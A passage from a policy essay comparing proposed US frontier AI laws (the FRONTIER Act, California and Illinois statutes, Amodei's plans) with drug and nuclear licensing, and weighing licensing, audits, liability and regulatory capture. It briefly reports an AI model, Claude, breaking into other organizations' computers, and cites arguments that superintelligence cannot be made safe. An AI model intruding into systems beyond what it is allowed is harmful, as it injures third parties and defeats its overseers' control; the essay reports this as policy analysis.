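However, the bill doesn't expressly require the company to follow the IVO's recommendations. A company could describe a weak plan, receive an unfavorable opinion and keep selling the model, unless the Under Secretary wrote a rule against this or the danger was urgent enough for an emergency order. The fines are much larger than in Illinois, at up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million.

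Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports this because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. However, companies could prefer the IVO with the easiest methods. To prevent this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The threat of losing a license matters because the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

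### An emergency brake

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the order could take effect immediately. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. Violations would be punishable by penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations by up to ten years in prison.

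These time limits protect companies from an indefinite ban based on old evidence. But courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose weeks of sales before a judge heard its case.

The bill is vague about when the Secretary could act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. The Secretary could argue that a model presents such a risk as soon as it can help novices make a pathogen. The company would reply that "imminent" means an attack is near. The Secretary's reading would make the law much closer to a general power over dangerous models.

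The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this rule, Anthropic might have been able to challenge the June directive in court, though the government could have argued that its national security concerns were a separate reason.

Developers don't need approval before release under this emergency power. A developer could put a model on sale the same day it published the required report, and the government would have to justify stopping it. An order might also come too late for a model with downloadable weights, because it would bind the developer and anyone working with it but wouldn't remove copies that other people had already made.

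### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce general consumer and criminal law, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The ban is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

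The sponsors intended the clause to apply to existing state laws, although the word "new" could suggest otherwise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish the framework required by federal law and arrange their first audit. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement even though the federal one had not yet taken effect.

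If an equivalent federal law passes, Illinois's agency can let developers comply with SB 315 by following that law instead, provided it also requires independent audits. This would spare companies from doing the same work twice without leaving a period when nobody was checking them.

### What the companies ask for

In July 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a law based on disclosure. It suggested covering developers with roughly $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. They would have to publish a safety framework and system cards, and lying about their compliance would be illegal. The proposal didn't include compulsory audits or a government power to stop a model.

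By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

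Evaluators inside a company could see a worrying result before managers decided how to respond, whereas an annual auditor might find it months later. Anthropic gave METR's staff desks and broad access to its systems in October, but that arrangement is voluntary. A law could require less willing companies to do the same.

Amodei's waiting period resembles the one in the 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA 60 days to object before a new medicine went on sale. His would start earlier, because it applies to a company's own use of a model in research, so it could cover a danger that approval before release would miss. But a waiting period makes a model safer only if someone examines the model during that time and can act on the results.

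Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their support for a slowdown doesn't commit them to any particular law. Altman proposed licensing in 2023 and has since turned against it, although OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

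### One failed test under each measure

Suppose the company in the biology example is large enough for every law to apply, and releases its model in March 2028, after the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan have taken effect in their current form.

| Measure | Would an outsider check the broken promise? | Would an outsider judge the danger? | Who could stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the attorney general investigated | No | Nobody under this law |
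| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, at the next yearly audit | No | Nobody under this law |
| EU code and AI Act | The AI Office could | External evaluators would usually test the model, and the Commission could assess it | The Commission, within the EU |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | No, because the order concerns hacking ability | Nobody under this order |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, at the next yearly audit | Yes, an IVO | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk was imminent |
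| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside the company might | Yes, through outside testing | The government, if it acted during training |

California and Illinois would both make the company publish a summary of the test result when it released the model, so critics could notice the broken promise that day. The Illinois auditor might not report it until early 2029, by which time many customers could be using a newer model. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

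Suppose the company had quietly raised its threshold from double to quadruple the day before release. Illinois would give it 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. The auditor would probably find that the company had complied, even though the model was just as dangerous. An IVO would still have to judge how dangerous the model was, and could tell the government that the safeguards were inadequate.

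Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere. The novices in the comparison group had the internet, so the company would struggle to argue that its model had only repeated what was already online. A weaker test without that group would have given the company a better defense, because neither an IVO nor the Secretary could easily tell how much the model had added.

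Under a rule like the one for medicines, the model would not have gone on sale in March. The company would first have had to persuade an authority that its safeguards could stop a determined novice, and any delay would have cost the company money while the public was protected. Even the strongest measure in the table, however, would let the company start selling the model and leave the government to prove that sales should stop.

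## Whether AI should be held to the standards of medicine and nuclear engineering

Many people think an AI developer should have to prove its case before it sells a model, because makers of medicines and reactors already do. "AI should finally be held to the same standard," write Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Spelled out, the comparison rests on five premises:

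1. The maker knows more about the product than the public does.
2. The product can harm people who never agreed to the risk.
3. The maker gains by understating the danger.
4. Outsiders can measure the danger.
5. Checking is worth what it costs.

The public has good reason not to take a company's word when the company knows more than everyone else, could hurt strangers, and profits from playing down the danger. But the kind of check to use depends on how well outsiders can measure the danger and what checking costs, and most of the disagreement is about those two questions.

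### What the maker knows, and who bears the risk

AI developers understand their products less well than reactor builders do. Engineers designed every valve in a reactor, whereas a model develops its abilities in training, and users discover some of them after release. An outsider who questions the company may therefore not learn much, though it is useful to learn that nobody there can answer an important question. The company also holds the evidence. When Claude broke into other organizations' computers, the first victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public knows about these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them.

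Consent matters because people may accept a risk for themselves that they have no right to impose on others. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated* that NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance that a launch will kill its crew, who are volunteers. But someone who caught a disease that a novice had made with a chatbot's help might never have used a chatbot or agreed to the risk.

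Many products that can injure bystanders don't need a license, and courts make the manufacturer pay for the harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, wants product liability and market pressure to discipline AI companies instead of an approval process. Constantin compares this with the European Union's new product rules, under which victims of faulty software will have to prove that a defect caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. However, Europe also has the AI Act, so it doesn't rely on liability alone.

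Liability deters harm best when the company can pay for the damage. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion in harm could pay at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it far too little. The threat is a stronger deterrent when a chatbot gives one person bad medical advice, provided the victim can prove that the advice caused the injury.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in late 2023, raises a different objection, that a rule about AI may regulate the wrong thing. Making a pathogen takes a laboratory and materials as well as instructions, so inspecting laboratories and companies that sell DNA might prevent more harm than licensing chatbots. Guha and colleagues were responding to a study in which chatbots had suggested four possible pandemic viruses to students within an hour, and they found much the same information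 on Wikipedia.

That comparison is out of date because current models can do far more than list viruses. The general point still holds for biology, where someone has to do the physical work, but it is much weaker for hacking, because a model can break into a computer on its own.

### Companies that advertise the danger

The heads of AI companies announce that their products might kill everyone, which drug companies don't do. Sam Altman has called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers all endorsed slower development within nine hours in September 2026. Several of them asked for strict limits again in early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us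 plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

AI companies may gain by exaggerating the danger of their products. A product that might end civilization sounds powerful, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that keep out new competitors.

But most of these warnings are about AI in general, or models that don't exist yet. A company loses money if people learn that the model it sells today is dangerous. A carmaker can sincerely care about road deaths and still hide a brake fault. METR also found that Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was more reassuring than the estimate in its private report.

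The third premise should therefore be that AI companies have a stake in what the public believes, and may overstate some dangers and understate others. This makes independent measurement more useful, because the public can't correct for the bias by assuming the truth is always worse than the company admits.

### A product with no set task

A drug reviewer considers a particular dose for a particular illness, and nuclear regulators compare a reactor's estimated frequency of core damage with a fixed benchmark. No comparable number exists for a general-purpose model. To see why, suppose we wanted to calculate the total harm a product is likely to do in a year:

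*R* = *n*₁*p*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂*h*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃*h*₃ + …

A product's expected harm is the sum of *n* × *p* × *h* over all the ways people use it, where *n* is how often people use it that way, *p* is the chance of harm each time, and *h* is the size of the harm. For a new antidepressant, most of the total comes from one use that researchers have studied in trials. A model has an open-ended list of uses, and nobody can estimate *n* for a use that people haven't invented yet. Guha and colleagues note that researchers call such models "taskless". Crash tests are informative because engineers know roughly how cars crash, but a regulator can't design an equivalent test for a product with no set task.

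Even with complete data, someone would have to decide how to compare different harms. Suppose model A has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of helping to start an epidemic that kills a million people, while model B contributes to five suicides a year. Model A has the higher expected toll, ten deaths a year, but in almost every year it would contribute to none, while B would contribute to five. Two careful reviewers with identical data could disagree about which model to withdraw. Reactor engineers have an easier job because they can add up the chances of many faults that lead to the same outcome, a damaged core.

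People who misuse AI also make *p* hard to estimate. Unlike a pump failure, misuse is deliberate. A criminal keeps trying until he finds a gap in a model's safeguards, so past failure rates are a poor guide.

These difficulties are serious, but regulators of medicine and nuclear power have worked despite some of them. The United States licensed reactors for decades before the NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Until then, engineers mainly had to show that a plant could survive a list of assumed accidents. The FDA doesn't calculate a total risk for a drug either, and it doesn't control every use. In 2006 David Radley and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for uses the agency had not approved. A regulator could similarly test a model for a few of the worst dangers and leave the rest to other laws.

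The nuclear comparison also has a limit, because even without accident statistics, engineers understood how water, steel and uranium behave. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies lack comparable knowledge of what happens inside their models. A list of assumed accidents is useful only if people can foresee the accidents, which is harder without such knowledge.

Testing before release can fail even when a system performs only one task. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that Epic, a medical software company, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in real use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged sepsis that the doctor already suspected.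 Outsiders found the problem by studying the tool in a hospital.

Outsiders can therefore measure some dangers of frontier AI well enough to act on, but not its overall danger. Their measurements can support a ban on a model that clearly helps novices make pathogens, though not an official certificate that a model is safe.

### Whether the four usual tools would work

Guha and colleagues examined whether American agencies could carry out four common proposals: disclosure, registration (a government list of models or developers), licensing and auditing.

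| Rule | In its favor | Main obstacle | A warning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An agency needs little expertise to ask for information | Someone has to check the answers | At best half of the federal agencies known to use AI had published the required list of uses |
| Registration | The government learns who is building what | A model's size may not match its danger | New York City officials feared that a rule on automated decisions would cover "every calculator and Excel document" |
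| Licensing | It can stop a product before it does harm | Models have no set task and change often | The FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, but each had a defined purpose |
| Auditing | It adds experts without a huge new agency | Auditors lack agreed standards and may depend on the client | New York City twice delayed its law on audits of hiring software because companies didn't know what it required |

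Technical standards take time to develop. American researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard that let different live scanners work together appeared in 1993. Without clear standards, inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same thing. Guha and colleagues describe an experiment in which health inspectors saw identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Training and peer review made the inspectors more consistent, so a new profession of AI auditors could presumably improve too.

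Some obstacles look smaller than they did in 2023. Guha and colleagues worried that a licensing agency might face an unmanageable number of models, but the American laws passed since then cover only a few large developers. Frequent updates are still a problem for both licensing and audits, and a new review after every change would delay security fixes. The FDA has tried to solve this for medical devices by approving a plan for certain future changes along with the device. The same approach would be harder for a general model, whose maker can't easily predict what an update will affect.

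Guha and colleagues favored incident reporting, whether mandatory or voluntary, and private audits overseen by a supervisory board. They were most skeptical of licensing and opposed creating a single new agency for all of AI.

### What strict rules have cost

Regulators who approve a dangerous drug hear about its victims, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify, and nobody blames the regulator by name for their deaths. Javorsky, who supports an FDA for AI, accepts that this makes drug regulators too cautious and that many small companies can't afford to comply with the rules. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $985 million. That figure includes spending on failed drugs and on some trials that a careful company would run even if no law required them.

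The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine or ten years. Javorsky attributes much of the decline to regulators' falling tolerance for risk, but she also mentions that the easiest discoveries came first and that new drugs have to compete with effective older ones. Nobody has convincingly shown how much each cause contributed.

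In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that drugs work, and the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that many of the drugs kept off the market might have been useless. A review of about 3,400 products already on sale found more than 1,000 ineffective.

The FDA's record suggests that slow drug reviews harmed patients and that rushed ones can too. The agency's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, but by 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 to drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved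 just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed their data.

Nuclear construction is even harder to interpret. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, were supposed to cost about $14 billion, but they cost around $35 billion and were seven years late. Regulation contributed, since a new rule about aircraft crashes forced engineers to change the building around the reactor. But the builders also started work before they had finished the detailed design, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

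Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied decades of American nuclear projects and found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, explained more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings, and workers had also become less productive. Regulation alone doesn't explain the timing either. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 through 1978, the years before the accident at Three Mile Island, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

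People who blame American regulation often point to South Korea, where Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that reactor construction costs had fallen. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that the comparison left out interest payments and that the Korean figures came from the industry without an independent audit. In 2012 and 2013, South Korea had to shut down several reactors after investigators discovered fake safety certificates for some of their parts.

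Making nuclear power too expensive can cause deaths if people burn more fossil fuel instead. Javorsky cites an International Atomic Energy Agency figure that nuclear power is about 600 times less deadly than oil for the same amount of electricity. Even Yudkowsky and Soares concede that safety rules can go too far. They suggest that slightly looser airline rules might save lives by making flights cheaper, so that some people fly instead of driving.

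The direct cost of checking an AI model is small by comparison. Brundage and colleagues guess that a basic audit would cost well under $1 million. Delaying the model's release would probably cost much more. Suppose a new model would bring its users $5 billion in benefits a month, and the feared disaster would do $10 trillion in damage. A two-month review would cost $10 billion in lost benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A ten-month review would have to cut it by more than 0.5 points. Nobody knows how much a review would reduce the risk, so people who agree about the costs can still disagree about whether to require one.

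The harm caused by delay also explains an apparent inconsistency in Amodei's views. In June 2026 he wanted AI models to face rigorous testing like cars, airplanes or drugs, and also wanted the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs more quickly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He could reasonably hold both views if he thinks drug regulation is slower than it needs to be and AI has hardly any regulation. Someone who supports the FDA's powers may still think it moves too slowly.

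### Foreign rivals and models anyone can download

If the United States held back three successive models for 60-day reviews, its companies could lose up to six months, and an eight-month lead over Chinese companies might shrink to two. The loss would be smaller if the reviews overlapped with work the companies had to do anyway, or if China slowed down too. Guha and colleagues warned that strict licensing would make foreign competition a bigger worry if other countries didn't adopt similar limits, and foreign developers would be hard to police.

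The FDA has partly solved a similar problem, because a foreign company can't sell a medicine in America without its approval. A rule for AI could likewise cover any developer that sold to American customers, so it wouldn't favor foreign companies in that market. Javorsky points out that the United States had nearly 59% of the global biotechnology sector by value in 2021 despite its strict drug laws, though high American drug prices and public research money also help explain that lead. A rule tied to American sales wouldn't cover a foreign army that builds AI for its own use.

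Whether a country should accept a risk to stay ahead depends on what the risk is. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that during the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million, even though Germany might then build the bomb first. Compton's reasoning applies only to a disaster that would kill people on both sides. If the danger is a wave of fraud or a few deaths, a government might sensibly decide that falling behind is worse.

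Checks after release are much less useful for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can recall the copies. This could be a reason to examine such models more strictly before release. But if a foreign company releases an equally capable model a year later, an American rule requiring stricter examination will have delayed the risk by only a year. That delay could still be valuable if hospitals, banks and software companies used it to strengthen their defenses.

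Guha and colleagues are more worried about losing the benefits of openness. One project that continuously scans open-source software has identified more than 30,000 problems, and independent researchers might find flaws in open models the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a software company can send out a repair, but a criminal can keep the flawed copy of a model. Javorsky thinks regulating open AI would be nearly impossible but calls the problem "a bit of a red herring", because only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. That argument is more persuasive for the first model with a new ability than for the cheaper copies that follow.

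### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. Large companies may even welcome expensive rules. A compliance program costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but 20% at a rival that brings in $100 million.

When AI companies asked in September 2026 for help to slow down together, Sacks replied that they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. He accused them of wanting a break from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and told them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had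 set off the debate, was "orchestrated". *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported in early December that he had called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture.

Some of the suspicion is well founded. Guha and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, made a tool for auditing such software and then worked with a political consulting firm to win support for New York City's audit law. Research has also linked lobbying by doctors to stricter licensing. People who want strong regulation share the concern. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking no rules are needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

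However, a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still be a good rule, so it makes more sense to judge it by its details than by its supporters' motives. The FRONTIER Act would apply its audit duty only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion, so it would be a poor way to shut out small startups. A rule would look more like regulatory capture if existing companies wrote the standards, or if approval protected them from lawsuits.

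A law can require approval and still leave companies liable, though Sacks's objection implies that it must choose between the two. American patients can usually sue the maker of a brand-name drug over an inadequate warning, even though the FDA approved the label, but for the riskiest medical devices, the agency's approval blocks many lawsuits. An AI law could follow the drug model, requiring companies to satisfy the regulator but keeping them liable afterward so that they still have a reason to be careful.

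### Where the positions divide

The main positions differ mostly on measurement and cost. Not everyone has discussed every premise, so some answers below are inferences from what people propose.

| Position | Does the maker know more? | Do strangers bear the risk? | Does the maker understate it? | Can outsiders measure it? | Is checking worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, as for drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well enough to set a standard | Yes, even with some delay |
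| Private audit under public supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with trained auditors | Yes |
| Disclosure first | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Not reliably yet | Yes for cheap checks, unproven for others |
| Resilience and institutional reform | Yes | Yes | Not the main issue | Partly, especially in real use | Yes, but other defenses need more attention |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, but it knows far too little | Yes, everyone | Yes | No test could show that superintelligence is safe | Checks aren't enough |
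| Sacks: liability and markets | Not his main concern | Courts can deal with it | No, it exaggerates | He questions METR's independence | Not for an approval process |

Javorsky's best argument for licensing is that it rewards careful companies. Before the FDA had its modern powers, a company that paid for thorough tests was at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Once every company had to test, they could compete to make better drugs. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders have asked for something similar at an even earlier stage: developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. The weakness of licensing is that someone must define what counts as proof, because without a clear standard companies would compete to persuade an official.

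Freedman and Hadfield want licensed private organizations to check AI, and expect engineers and insurers to build a new profession around them. Freedman has an interest in the outcome because he runs Fathom, which campaigns for these organizations. Freedman and Hadfield's comparison covers three different arrangements. The government decides whether a drug can go on sale, private firms audit company accounts, and Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its planes. Holding AI to "the same standard" could therefore mean almost anything from a government veto to an accountant's opinion. Their proposal is closest to financial auditing, and its advantage is that auditors could start before officials had acquired all the necessary expertise.

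People who want disclosure first think a legislature should learn which tests work before requiring any. This is sensible if mistakes in the meantime are small enough to correct, but much riskier if a single failure could kill millions of people.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to prepare for dangerous uses instead of relying mainly on safe models or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They consider resilience the most neglected defense, which could include repairing software faster or checking who orders DNA. They also want to reform institutions rather than just protect them. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than anyone can run clinical trials, they would ask how to speed up the trials without making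 them less safe.

This position is compatible with outside scrutiny, because hospitals and software companies can prepare better if they know what new models can do. But it makes approval before release less important. If a similar model will soon be available elsewhere, stopping one company helps mainly by giving everyone else time to prepare. The approach is weakest against a danger that spreads faster than society can respond, such as a new pandemic.

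Yudkowsky and Soares accept the case against trusting AI companies more fully than anyone else here, but they don't think meeting the standards of medicine or aviation would be enough. They think nobody can currently build superintelligence safely, "no matter how cautious and rigorous their engineering approach is", and they have called for an international halt. They consider Amodei's estimate far too optimistic, though even its low end, 10%, is 27 times NASA's limit for a crew of volunteers. The two figures aren't really comparable, since Amodei's is a guess about civilization and NASA's is an engineering estimate for a single mission.

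Their argument depends on the claim that people won't get a second chance. Drug law improved after the 1937 elixir and again after thalidomide because most people survived and could change the rules. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system killed everyone, that way of learning would be useless, and an auditor who caught 95% of faults would not be nearly good enough. People who favor licensing or audits generally expect smaller failures to come first and give useful warning. The 2026 break-ins were such failures, and Anthropic and OpenAI changed their testing afterward, but neither company had understood what the earliest signs meant.
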